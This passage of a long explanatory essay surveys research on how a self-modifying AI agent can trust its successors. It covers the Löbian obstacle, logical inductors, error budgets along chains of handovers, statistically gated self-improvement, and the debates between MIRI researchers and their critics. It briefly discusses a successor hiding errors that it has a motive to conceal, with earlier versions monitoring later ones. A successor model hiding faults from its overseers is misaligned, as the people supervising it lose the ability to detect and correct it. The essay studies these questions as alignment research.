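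A more general theorem in *Logical Induction* rules out this pattern for a logical inductor in the long run. In this theorem, the weight can be any continuous function of the later prices that an efficient program can write down, including the probability that the successor picks a given plan. If the successor picks plans at random, with probabilities that depend continuously on its prices, and never picks one priced below 0.9, its predecessor eventually expects at least about 90 per cent of the chosen plans to be safe.

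That continuity matters because a sharp rule for acting can fail even when self-trust holds. For example, a hostile operator upstream might read the successor's prices and release a flood on each day that the successor gives "it is safe to open the gates" a price of 0.9 or more, and do nothing on other days. That statement is then a liar sentence, and its price converges to 0.9. If the successor opens the gates whenever the price is at least 0.9, it opens them only on flood days. Over long enough periods, such days repeatedly make up about one in ten. The inductor's self-trust holds throughout, because the statement is true about 90 per cent of the time. If the successor instead opened the gates with a probability that rose gradually from 0 at a price of 0.9 to 1 at a price of 0.91, it would eventually almost never open them.

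An agent also has to judge actions that it does not take. A logical inductor's beliefs about what would follow from a false statement may be reasonable while it remains unsure that the statement is false, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this. They note that this matters for decisions because a deterministic program that compares three actions has to consider what would happen if it produced outputs that it will not produce. The 2013 assignment can similarly misjudge an option when it gives probability 0 to the agent taking it.

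Finally, a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It does not choose actions or select which sentences deserve more thought. A successor could use a reliable inductor to predict that opening the gates will flood the valley, and still open them because its program pursues another goal. To trust the successor's actions, the agent must separately establish how the successor's program turns beliefs into actions.

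### When an argument is known only to exist

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest another way a reasoner might trust itself. They want to formalise the arguments mathematicians use to make good guesses without proof. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. This estimate can be revised. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and so more likely to be prime. This and other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

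A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a statement and a set of such arguments and estimates the statement's probability. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, which further arguments can change. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six.

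Suppose an estimator sees an argument that a convincing argument for X exists, but doesn't see the convincing argument itself. This resembles Weaver's machine, which knows that a proof exists but can't act until it has the proof. An estimator that trusted itself would immediately raise its estimate for X. Christiano and colleagues think Löb's theorem would not prevent this, because the estimator can treat the existence of the argument as a reason to believe X without giving a high probability to the material implication "if a convincing argument for X exists, then X". Löb's proof needs such an implication as a premise to combine with other sentences, whereas the estimator has only a rule for revising its estimates, whose effect a later counterargument can cancel.

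A logical inductor avoids the paradoxes differently, by using gradual thresholds. If φ has a probability of at least p given that the later self believes it, then by the ordinary rules of probability, the implication "if the later self believes φ, then φ" also has a probability of at least p. The inductor therefore accepts the implication to a high degree.

Christiano and colleagues also consider liar sentences. A sentence's defended estimate is roughly the highest estimate its supporters can always restore, whatever arguments its opponents produce. Let G be equivalent to "the defended estimate of G is below 1". If G's defended estimate were 1, G would be false, so a good estimator cannot give every true sentence a defended estimate of 1. They expect G to be true, with a defended estimate slightly below 1. The gap would be the probability the estimator gives to being unsound itself, meaning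 that some true sentence has a defended estimate of 0. The 2013 assignment instead gives probability 1 to the corresponding liar sentence, which is false.

They then ask whether self-trust would let an estimator that accepts ZFC conclude that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its own axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that those axioms are consistent. If knowing that a proof exists persuades the estimator, it should be almost sure that each finite set is consistent. There are only countably many such sets, so it should also be almost sure that all of them are consistent. It should then be almost sure that ZFC is consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.

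Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculation that can't be tested without a clearer idea of how an estimator works. The step from each finite set to all of them also relies on countable additivity. The 2013 assignment cannot be countably additive, and adding that property to RKf's rules produces the ω-inconsistent theory RKσ. An estimator that reasoned this way about its own arguments would have to avoid the same problem.

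## How confidence changes along a chain of successors

Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that its next handover will go well, meaning that the successor will be as safe as the agent itself. It should usually be much less confident that a long series of handovers will all go well. If each handover goes well with probability 0.99 given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that a hundred in a row go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

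Researchers who hoped to use proofs had much longer chains in mind, of perhaps a billion self-modifications. If every step carries the same risk, an agent can be 99 per cent sure of completing such a chain only if each step has less than about a one in a hundred billion chance of failing. Experience could hardly justify that much confidence in a single self-modification, which is one reason these researchers looked to formal proof.

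If 99 per cent is the agent's confidence in each handover taken separately, the chance that all hundred succeed depends on whether and how the handovers are related. If the only possible failure is a hidden fault that would ruin all of them, that chance is 99 per cent. If exactly one handover will fail, and each is equally likely to be that one, the agent is still right to be 99 per cent confident in each, but the chance that all hundred succeed is zero.

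The union bound limits the probability that at least one step fails to the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities, however the failures are related. For a hundred steps with a 1 per cent risk each, the sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the sum is 0.1, so every step succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9. If the failures were independent, this probability would be only slightly higher, at about 0.905.

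These figures give the chance that nothing ever goes wrong. The hundredth successor may still be safe if later agents repair earlier mistakes. If a safe agent builds a faulty successor 1 per cent of the time, and a faulty agent builds a safe one 20 per cent of the time, the hundredth successor has about a 95 per cent chance of being safe. But a faulty agent may not recognise its fault or want to correct it, and a later repair doesn't help if the agent has already flooded the valley.

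### Errors with a finite sum

Confidence does not have to decay to zero along the chain if the risk at each handover falls quickly enough. Suppose the agent accepts a total risk of δ and allows a risk of δ/(k(k+1)) at the kth handover. Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the risks of the first n handovers sum to δ(1 − 1/(n+1)), which is below δ however long the chain is. By the union bound, the agent can be at least 1 − δ confident that no handover will ever fail.

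A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post on Löb's theorem claimed that the product of infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 is always 0. Another replied with the factors e⁻¹, e^(−1/2), e^(−1/4) and so on, whose exponents add up to −2, so their product is e⁻², or about 0.135. The first commenter conceded, but suggested that Löb's theorem would then hold for a system that treats a probability of 1 − ε as proof. That does not follow, because Armstrong's counterexample works at every threshold above 0.

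If every error is below 1, the product stays above 0 exactly when the errors have a finite sum. Errors that shrink towards zero aren't always enough. With errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the first n steps all go well is 1/(n+1), which is below 1 per cent after a hundred steps.

### What a shrinking risk costs

An agent can't simply decide that a handover has a risk of one in twenty million. It needs evidence, and the amount depends on what it wants to know. Suppose the agent at the reservoir tests each successor on randomly drawn simulated floods, scoring 1 if the dam holds and 0 if it doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average score over n floods exceeds the true average by 0.05 or more is at most e^(−2n × 0.05²). To keep this chance below α, the agent needs about 200 × ln(1/α) floods. With δ = 0.05, this gives:

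| Step | Permitted risk | Simulated floods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 740 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 1,540 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 2,440 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 3,360 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000000005 | 6,130 |

The permitted risk falls by a factor of 500,000 between step 1 and step 1,000, but the number of floods needed at each step grows only by a factor of about 4.6, because it depends on the logarithm of the risk. The first thousand successors need about three million floods in total. If the agent accepted a 5 per cent risk at every step, the total would be about 600,000, but the union bound would give no guarantee after twenty steps.

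Narrowing the margin of error requires many more simulated floods than raising the confidence level does. A margin of 0.005 instead of 0.05 requires a hundred times as many. Comparing a successor with its predecessor requires four times as many floods as the table gives, because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1. To show at step 1,000 that fewer than one flood in a million overtops the dam, the agent needs about 17 million simulated floods without a failure.

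An agent can't establish that a successor's theory is sound by sampling its theorems. One false theorem makes the theory unsound, but a sample can only bound how common false theorems are among those the agent is likely to draw. The agent also has no general way to check whether the sampled theorems are true, since no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. If it checks a theorem by looking for a proof, it relies on its own theory, which may share the successor's faults.

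PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is an unsound theory that would pass. If PA is consistent, this theory proves nothing false about any finite computation, so a tester who checks numbers one at a time will never refute its false axiom.

### Three sources of doubt

Whether an agent's doubts add up along the chain depends on their source. Each rewrite can introduce a new error, such as a bug in the code, so this kind of risk accumulates. It is the kind that reduces confidence to 0.37 and that an error budget with a finite sum can limit.

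The classical descent through weaker theories introduces no new errors if each agent checks its proofs correctly, but each successor must use a theory at a lower level than its predecessor's. The levels are indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors must end. A chain that permits some risk of error can continue forever with a finite total risk, because each agent can permit its successor half the risk it was permitted itself.

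Doubt about a flaw that all generations would share does not grow with the length of the chain. Suppose all the agents use the same axioms, and the first agent is 99 per cent confident that those axioms are sound. If they are unsound, every agent is affected, so the doubt is 1 per cent whether there is one successor or a thousand. The classical ladder is similar, since all its theories are sound if PA is. Machine-checked proofs appeal to researchers partly because they add very little error beyond the doubt about the axioms.

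An agent that is 99 per cent confident in each handover needs to know how much of the remaining doubt comes from a flaw shared by all the handovers. If a shared flaw accounts for 0.9 percentage points and fresh error at each handover for 0.1, the chance that a hundred handovers all go well is about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if all the errors were independent. But a shared flaw is harder to find, because each agent checks its successor with the same faulty axioms.

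Agents can also lose a little confidence each time they form beliefs about a successor's beliefs. Suppose each agent trusts the next one's probabilities to within 0.01, and agent 100 is 95 per cent confident that the dam will hold. Agent 99 hears this and can be 94 per cent confident. Agent 98 hears only from agent 99 and can be 93 per cent confident, and this confidence falls to zero by the time the report reaches agent 0. If the loss at each step is 0.0001 instead, agent 0 can still be 94 per cent confident.

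In Armstrong's version of the derivability conditions, the corresponding margins can be arbitrarily small, so one can choose them to have a finite sum. This loss only lowers the confidence that an agent can draw from the report. It does not mean, as a fresh error would, that something has gone wrong with a successor. In the classical descent, by contrast, each agent remains certain of what its successor proves, but the successor must prove less.

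The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers any computable choice of later day, so an inductor can compare today's beliefs directly with those it will have in a hundred days, without passing reports through the days in between. This leaves one error term instead of a hundred, though the theorem doesn't give the size of that error on a particular day. If the inductor went one day at a time, there would be no guarantee that the errors had a finite sum, because errors can tend to zero and still add up to infinity.

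A similar loss occurs when an agent predicts its successor's choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties through self-modification. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax one of these conditions, so that an agent can be slightly wrong about which option its future self will judge best. The error carries over to the result without growing, so if it is at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to the agent. This requires the same ε to hold for every modification the agent considers, and the error is a permanent obstacle unless learning reduces ε to zero.

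### Accepting changes by statistical test

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is useful, which he called a Gödel machine. Such proofs are hard to find for complex learning systems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and give all the tests a single error budget. The procedure, in a later revision of the paper, works as follows:

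1. A proposer suggests a change, such as a lower learning rate, and may screen it on a few cases.
2. The system freezes the candidate and the current version, fixes the scoring rule and the test, and sets aside part of its budget. For the kth attempt, this can be δ/(k(k+1)).
3. It scores both versions on freshly drawn cases.
4. If the candidate passes the test, it replaces the current version. The system spends the amount it set aside whether the candidate passes or not.

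One of the tests bets like a trader in a logical inductor's market. It starts with $1 and bets a fraction of its money on each case, gaining if the candidate scores higher and losing if it scores lower. If the candidate is no better on average, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the results any number of times and accept the candidate once the money reaches $1/α. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt requires $40. A test that bets a fifth of its money each time reaches $40 after 21 wins in a row.

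By the union bound, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so earlier results can influence later proposals in any way. But each test must be valid given everything that has already happened, so it needs fresh cases.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use the same kind of budget to set a lower bound on the total gain of agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Each accepted change has a minimum gain and a probability of falling short of it. If these probabilities add up to at most 0.05, the final agent exceeds the first by at least the sum of the minimum gains with at least 95 per cent probability, even if the steps depend on one another.

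Wu and colleagues tested their procedure on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, they compared it with a rule that accepted any candidate that did better on eight screening cases. At the looser of two accuracy requirements, the screening rule in 76.5 per cent of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, while the statistical procedure accepted no such changes in any run. The statistical procedure ended with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7 per cent against 75.8 per cent, but used about nine times as many comparisons.

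This result supports careful testing more than a total budget. A rule that allowed a 5 per cent error at every test, with no overall limit, also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons. In simulations with artificial gains and losses, the budget did reduce the share of runs with a mistake, from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes, so final performance was worse in all four settings.

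Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on an image classifier, but only for two attempts. The first candidate gained about 12 percentage points over 25,000 comparisons and passed. The second, trained from the newly adopted classifier, had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the test and was not adopted. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two attempts are too few to judge how it would perform over a long line of successors.

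### Gates that stop accepting changes

A system that rejects every change also satisfies the guarantee, and in practice a strict budget can lead a system to reject nearly every change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tried two versions of the statistical Gödel machine's test on question-answering and programming tasks. Over 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one version never accepted a change and the other accepted three. The validation sets had only 200 examples. At that size, with δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding test in Wu and colleagues' paper would require an observed gain of about 19 percentage points at the first attempt and a larger gain at later attempts.

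Gao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. Each accepted change lets the system be more lenient with later ones. In their experiments, about 3 per cent of the changes their method accepted were not improvements, compared with 46 per cent for a rule that accepts any change with a higher score.

This guarantee suits a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse better than it suits the agent at the reservoir. Gao and colleagues set the permitted share at 30 per cent, so 30 of 100 accepted changes could be unacceptable on average. They also count a change as unacceptable only if it loses at least 10 percentage points. Ten successors in a row could therefore lose 9 points each, or 90 in total, without any of the changes counting as unacceptable. According to Wu and colleagues, statisticians who study updates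 to medical software call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Their own procedure avoids it by requiring every change to be an improvement.

Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that strict gates face a more general limit. Suppose a gate uses a fixed set of measurements to classify each change as safe or unsafe, and safe and unsafe changes can look alike. If the risk permitted at step k falls like 1/k², as δ/(k(k+1)) does, the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes on average, even over an endless line of successors. In one example, a gate whose permitted risks add up to 1 over a million steps accepts at most about 87 safe changes. The result for endless lines does not apply to some schedules whose risks fall more slowly but still have a finite sum.

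An agent can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence as the chain of successors grows, as in the table of simulated floods, because the added evidence makes its measurements more precise. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for tests with a limited amount of evidence per attempt, but note that it has little bearing on practice. For 512 comparisons with two possible outcomes each, their upper limit on the average number of accepted changes is 2⁵¹² × δ.

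More evidence doesn't help if no large improvements remain. Cai and colleagues show that their main rule has a performance ceiling, because a candidate's gains on failed tasks must cover the losses that the rule allows on tasks the agent already does well. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks, the rule allows an average change of 5 points on those tasks, and measurement errors add another 2 points. A candidate can gain at most 5 points overall, but the rule requires a gain of about 6.75. Measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise this ceiling, although the amount of testing needed can still grow as the remaining improvements get smaller.

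### A judge that stays the same

The budget limits mistakes about a declared score. If a candidate raises the average score by one point but opens every gate once in 10,000 decisions, the test may accept it, and this would not count as a mistake because the average rose. The budget also assumes that the score measures the right thing. If there is a 3 per cent chance that it doesn't, and δ is 0.05, the agent can be only 92 per cent confident that every accepted change is a real improvement. All the generations share the score, so the 3 per cent is subtracted only once, but no later test with the same score will reveal the fault.

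*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the statistical Gödel machine and considers systems that also produce their own data and evaluators. The usual statistical guarantees assume that these come from outside. Sengupta notes that without this assumption the guarantees may still hold but are unproven, and he treats the matter as an open conjecture. His system solved four or five more of 52 programming tasks with two strong language models, in single runs. Sengupta left the statistical gate out of these runs to save time, so they are not evidence for it.

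Wu and colleagues let a candidate change the model, the training procedure or the code for a task, but they keep the evaluator, the test, the access to fresh data and the record of the remaining budget outside its control. By contrast, in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, the machine can modify its own axioms and even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so is useful.

This restriction explains how a statistical Gödel machine avoids the Löbian obstacle. A successor can propose changes, but the same gate decides whether to accept them, so no agent has to trust a successor's judgement about what is safe. If a successor brings its own gate, the old certificates don't cover the changes that the new gate accepts. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise says that when any mechanism for selecting future successors is revised,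 someone has to check its guarantees again. The agent at the reservoir could test a new gate on plans whose outcomes it already knows. But it wanted a successor to find plans that it could not assess itself, and it has no answers for those plans to score the gate against.

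## How researchers have judged these schemes

Nearly all the published judgments of these schemes come from a small group of MIRI staff, people who attended its workshops, and researchers who advised a possible funder. They disagree about what it would take to remove the Löbian obstacle and whether anyone building an AI system would run into it, but they rarely dispute the theorems.

### Did probability remove the obstacle?

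Yudkowsky announced the 2013 draft in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, calling it "a possible fundamental triumph over Tarski's theorem". He was more careful about self-modification. Nobody had yet shown whether the new logic solved the Löbian obstacle, which he saw as a gap in agent design that only a design could fill. He wanted a computable theory and a worked example before he would count it as solved.

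Armstrong sounded more confident that April. Under his post on Löb's theorem, a reader asked whether defining an AI that can modify itself without weakening its mathematics would be another very difficult problem. Armstrong took the obstacle to be the loss of strength at each handover, as in the descent from T₁₀₀ to PA. He replied that this was "pretty much done", because an agent could trust its future copies probabilistically, though it would need a P that was defined and computable. But no program can compute a coherent P over PA, so a real agent would have to use approximations, and in 2013 nobody had shown how much of this trust it could keep when using them.

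In his first post on Payor's lemma (2023), Demski wrote that probabilistic self-trust faces no Löbian obstacle. He meant that Löb's theorem does not hold for threshold belief. This alone does not give an agent a reason to rely on a successor.

All three judgments can therefore be right. Logical induction later provided a computable theory with a form of self-trust, but not the worked example that Yudkowsky had asked for.

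Yudkowsky also described a difficulty specific to probabilistic reasoning in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Proof is monotonic, meaning that a valid proof that a successor is safe stays valid whatever the agent learns later. The agent can therefore let an untrusted program suggest successors, as long as it checks the proofs that come with them. If the program offers probabilistic evidence instead, checking it is not enough, because the program may have left something out. The facts it supplies might all be true and make a successor 99 per cent likely to be safe, when one omitted fact would lower the figure to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only "a very crude extension" of their results to probabilistic environments, and left open how a probabilistic agent should decide which successors to approve.

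Early readers differed about how much the 2013 logic mattered. One commenter grew more confident in MIRI because the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers seemed interested. Another found the mathematics interesting but its relevance to AI safety unclear. A reader of Armstrong's post asked whether the result was as significant as Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from general requirements on reasonable belief, or Judea Pearl's methods for causal reasoning. Someone who had attended part of the workshop said it wasn't, but considered the result worthwhile.

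### Steinhardt's criticism

In *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (November 2013), MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, used the new logic as an example of a discovery that came later than it should have, since the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on machine learning and program verification, replied that the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it.

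He gave two reasons to doubt that the Löbian obstacle would matter. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about what programs will do, although no general method can decide such questions for every program.

Muehlhauser answered that he cited the result because it was among the most important to come out of MIRI's first workshops. He could not yet tell whether it was a breakthrough in logic. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance, but he thought Steinhardt had partly missed the point. Nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People do reason this way, which suggests that such a framework exists without showing what it is.

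Steinhardt said he had not meant to dismiss a problem merely because people can solve it. He thought human reasoning was so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems were a strange place to start. Another commenter argued that people predict their own behaviour by rough extrapolation rather than logical inference, and that an AI could do the same without meeting the obstacle.

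In another discussion, a reader raised a related objection: any real theorem prover has some small chance of error, which seemed to ruin both the Löbian argument and the proposed solution. Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities. But researchers did not yet understand how to reason probabilistically about logical statements, so MIRI was studying self-reference in ordinary logic, which they understood very well. The problems might disappear once probabilities were introduced, but Fallenstein saw no overwhelming reason to expect it. Fallenstein added that an AI would probably use deduction to study another AI's source code, even if it needed probabilities to allow for the imperfect processor running the code.

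Yudkowsky compared the proof-based models to a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Describing such a machine is far from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe it even in theory would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a practical version. He admitted that self-modifying AI might not be like chess. He wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem would bring anyone closer to a safe AI, since the people able to build one might solve the problem along the way.

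A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objected that the paper had chosen one model of a self-improving AI when there might be ten billion equally plausible ones, including models based on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. The commenter thought it better to wait until it was clearer what real systems would look like. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on an economy that builds another economy with the same basic values. He argued that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then say exactly where it fails. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which had helped its critics state their objections formally.

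This is a good defence of studying simplified models in general, but a weaker answer to the commenter, who asked why this particular simplification was worth studying.

### What program analysis can prove

A program analyser checks whether a program meets a specification, such as "the program never reads memory it has not reserved". It returns a proof that the program does, a counterexample showing that it does not, or no answer. Because it can return no answer, it can be useful without solving the halting problem, the undecidable problem of telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Steinhardt pointed out that an AI could use an analyser in the same way to check whether a proposed change is safe. If the analyser returns no answer, the AI tries another change that is easier to analyse.

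A commenter who worked on program semantics disputed the claim that undecidability rarely causes trouble. The commenter wrote that researchers in that field face undecidability constantly and cope by designing restricted languages and studying only some of the possible programs.

Fallenstein raised a different objection, which settles this part of the dispute. An agent willing to reject any successor it found hard to analyse could still be unable to approve one that reasons as it does, so the Löbian obstacle does not depend on whether an agent can judge every possible successor.

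Steinhardt proposed that an AI accept a change to its program only if the change came with a proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with this idea. We would trust such an AI because whatever it proves safe is safe, but Löb's theorem prevents the AI from using the same argument about a successor with the same rule. The first AI in a long series also cannot understand the millionth in detail, because a far more capable machine will have designed it. The first AI therefore needs a general reason to think that each machine will build only safe successors.

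Another commenter gave the same answer, focusing on the analyser. Existing tools avoid Löb's theorem, on this account, because a human programmer has chosen what kind of proof they look for, and because their output never includes the claim that they are sound. This is still true when an analyser is run on its own code, which Steinhardt said causes no special difficulty. Checking that the code never misuses memory doesn't require the claim that everything the analyser reports is true.

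Steinhardt's objection about the lack of examples is harder to dismiss. His experience with AI and verification suggested that the Löbian obstacle would not be a problem, and he wanted to see a concrete case of a self-modifying system running into it. Fallenstein could offer toy models in which an agent reasons by logic from an exact description of its world, but said a realistic example was impossible because nobody could write down any general AI that acts in the real world.

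Fallenstein and Steinhardt identified where they disagreed. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to improve itself through billions of small changes. Fallenstein thought that, with ordinary human care, the emulation would either end up with different values or stop early because it could not be confident enough to go on. The only way Fallenstein knew to get the required confidence was formally verified proof. Fallenstein described Steinhardt as believing that some kind of reasoning more like a human's than a theorem prover's would probably be safe enough and would not be subject to Löb's theorem. Steinhardt accepted this description with some hedging. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it.

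In the same thread, a sceptic argued that if experts in AI and theorem proving ignored MIRI's insight, the most likely explanation was that MIRI had overestimated it. Someone writing for MIRI replied that it had not yet published on the obstacle in any journal or conference proceedings, and that it did not expect much interest because it thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. Systems that rewrite their own training procedures, code and prompts have since appeared. Those built by Wu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues use statistical tests to decide which changes to keep.

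### Leaving the problem to the AI

Christiano, who supplied the idea for the 2013 logic, also made the most detailed case that AI safety does not depend on this kind of work. Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* starts with an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. When A considers whether to build a successor B, the value of a future that contains B is one more quantity to estimate. If A does not predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, it will give B the right weight in its decision without proving that B's beliefs are true.

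If this is right, a human-level reasoner would handle self-improvement as a special case of deciding under uncertainty about logical facts. Researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to building such a reasoner, and if they didn't, they could leave it to the reasoner.

One objection is that a long line of successors requires extreme confidence at every step. Christiano replied that talk of billions of changes is misleading, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the earlier design work is obsolete. He considered "tens" of changes an extreme case. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent risk of failure, the probability that every step succeeds is about 90 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a hundred.

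A system loses little speed by collecting small changes into larger ones. If it waits until its changes add up to a 30 per cent gain, it never works at less than 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the speed it could have had. Related changes also tend to fail together, so their separate risks do not simply add up. And the old system can easily supervise a change with a small benefit, since the new version is hardly more capable.

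Christiano worries most about errors that the new system has a motive to hide. He considers them unlikely to arise by accident, because a bug would have to subtly change the program's aims while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. He would look for these errors by having earlier versions watch their successors work.

Yudkowsky had argued against relying on tests when a change could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to how an AI represents its goals. Each test leaves a separate chance of failure, whereas proofs from true axioms leave none. He expected early self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, an environment regular enough for something like proof to apply. Both positions depend partly on how many changes there will be and how independent their risks are, which neither author measured.

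Another objection is that a first AI with a faulty standard of reasoning could pass the fault on forever. If it regards a valid form of argument as an error, it will build successors that reject that form too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to accept whatever forms of argument lead to correct predictions, whether or not its designers included them. He thinks people came to trust themselves by observing how often they were right.

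On this view, an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that other evidence can override. Suppose Christiano learns that he gives 49 per cent to "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". He then comes to believe the sentence, because he has learned something that his original probability didn't take into account. The liar sentence causes him no special trouble, since he never adopted a rule requiring him to keep his earlier belief.

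The argument depends heavily on the assumption that an agent can estimate the value of any successor without bias. An agent that can do this has already solved most of the problem of whom to trust. The agent at the reservoir has to get such an estimate for a successor that finds plans the agent cannot assess. Christiano acknowledges that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and what that knowledge consists of. He thinks these questions need different methods from rules that license an agent to build successors. He considers such rules unpromising unless they also improve the agent's predictions.

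### The reviews of 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked advisers and outside experts to assess recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews. None of the three papers is about the 2013 logic, and *Logical Induction* is not among them, so the reviews don't assess either.

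The first paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is the most closely related to the Löbian obstacle. It implements a version of the classical ladder in HOL, a logic that computer scientists use for machine-checked proofs. Each rung assumes one more inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. If a formula is provable with n of these cardinals, the system can prove that the formula is true by assuming n + 1. A program could then check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any fixed depth.

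The outside reviewer called this work "an important milestone" towards the formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the paper did not apply the method to any self-updating program, and it seemed to lack a working proof checker inside the logic.

Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers admired the paper but doubted that the problem was real. One agreed with Christiano's essay and expected that probabilistic reasoners would not have this problem if they judged their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. This reviewer still thought there was room for legitimate disagreement, and rated the work about as promising as other AI safety proposals. The other expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it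 helped, and rated the work "less promising than usual".

*Inductive Coherence*, which describes a program whose probabilities approach a coherent assignment in a well-behaved way, received less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer objected that the program takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that no program could compute how close its current probabilities are to their limits. Another wanted natural examples in which the program gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not.

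The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought it had little to do with safety. A system that misses a pattern can be harmless if it is suitably unsure. Meeting the paper's standard also doesn't prevent a system from being certain of something unproven today, as long as it would correct this with more computing. The reviewer preferred work on definite faults in working systems. For example, Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn from rewards, tends to overestimate how good situations are, and a modified version corrects this.

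None of the reviews concerns logical inductors, but two of these complaints also apply to them. The known algorithm for them is far too slow to use, and no general method can calculate when their probabilities become reliable.

The third paper, on predicting the outcomes of computations that may take arbitrarily long to finish, is the least related to self-trust. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) largely accepts one reviewer's opinion that the paper adds very little to what was known. Another reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and MIRI then filled them with clarifications.

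Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's reply, recorded his predictions before the reviews began. He put the chance of an internal reviewer rating the HOL paper's importance for AI risk as "bad" at 55 per cent, "meh" at 30 per cent and "good" at 15 per cent. For *Inductive Coherence*, the figures were 45, 35 and 20. He had not expected serious technical flaws, but one reviewer judged that the third paper's proofs, as written, did not establish its results.

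### What MIRI conceded and what it defended

Soares agreed with the sceptics on the main technical question. He thought it most likely that "principled probabilistic reasoning wouldn't encounter analogous problems with reflection", and noted in support that people more or less trust themselves. He said MIRI aimed to turn that intuition into mathematics, and cited the forthcoming paper on logical induction as a recent success. He did not find *Inductive Coherence* or the paper on delayed outcomes very interesting alone. The method in the first respected logical relations between sentences, the method in the second learned statistical patterns, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical inductors.

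He thought the theory was relevant even to agents that rely on rules of thumb, because a rule that approximates a failed ideal method will probably fail too. Self-referential sentences can also cause trouble outside formal logic, so it helps to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

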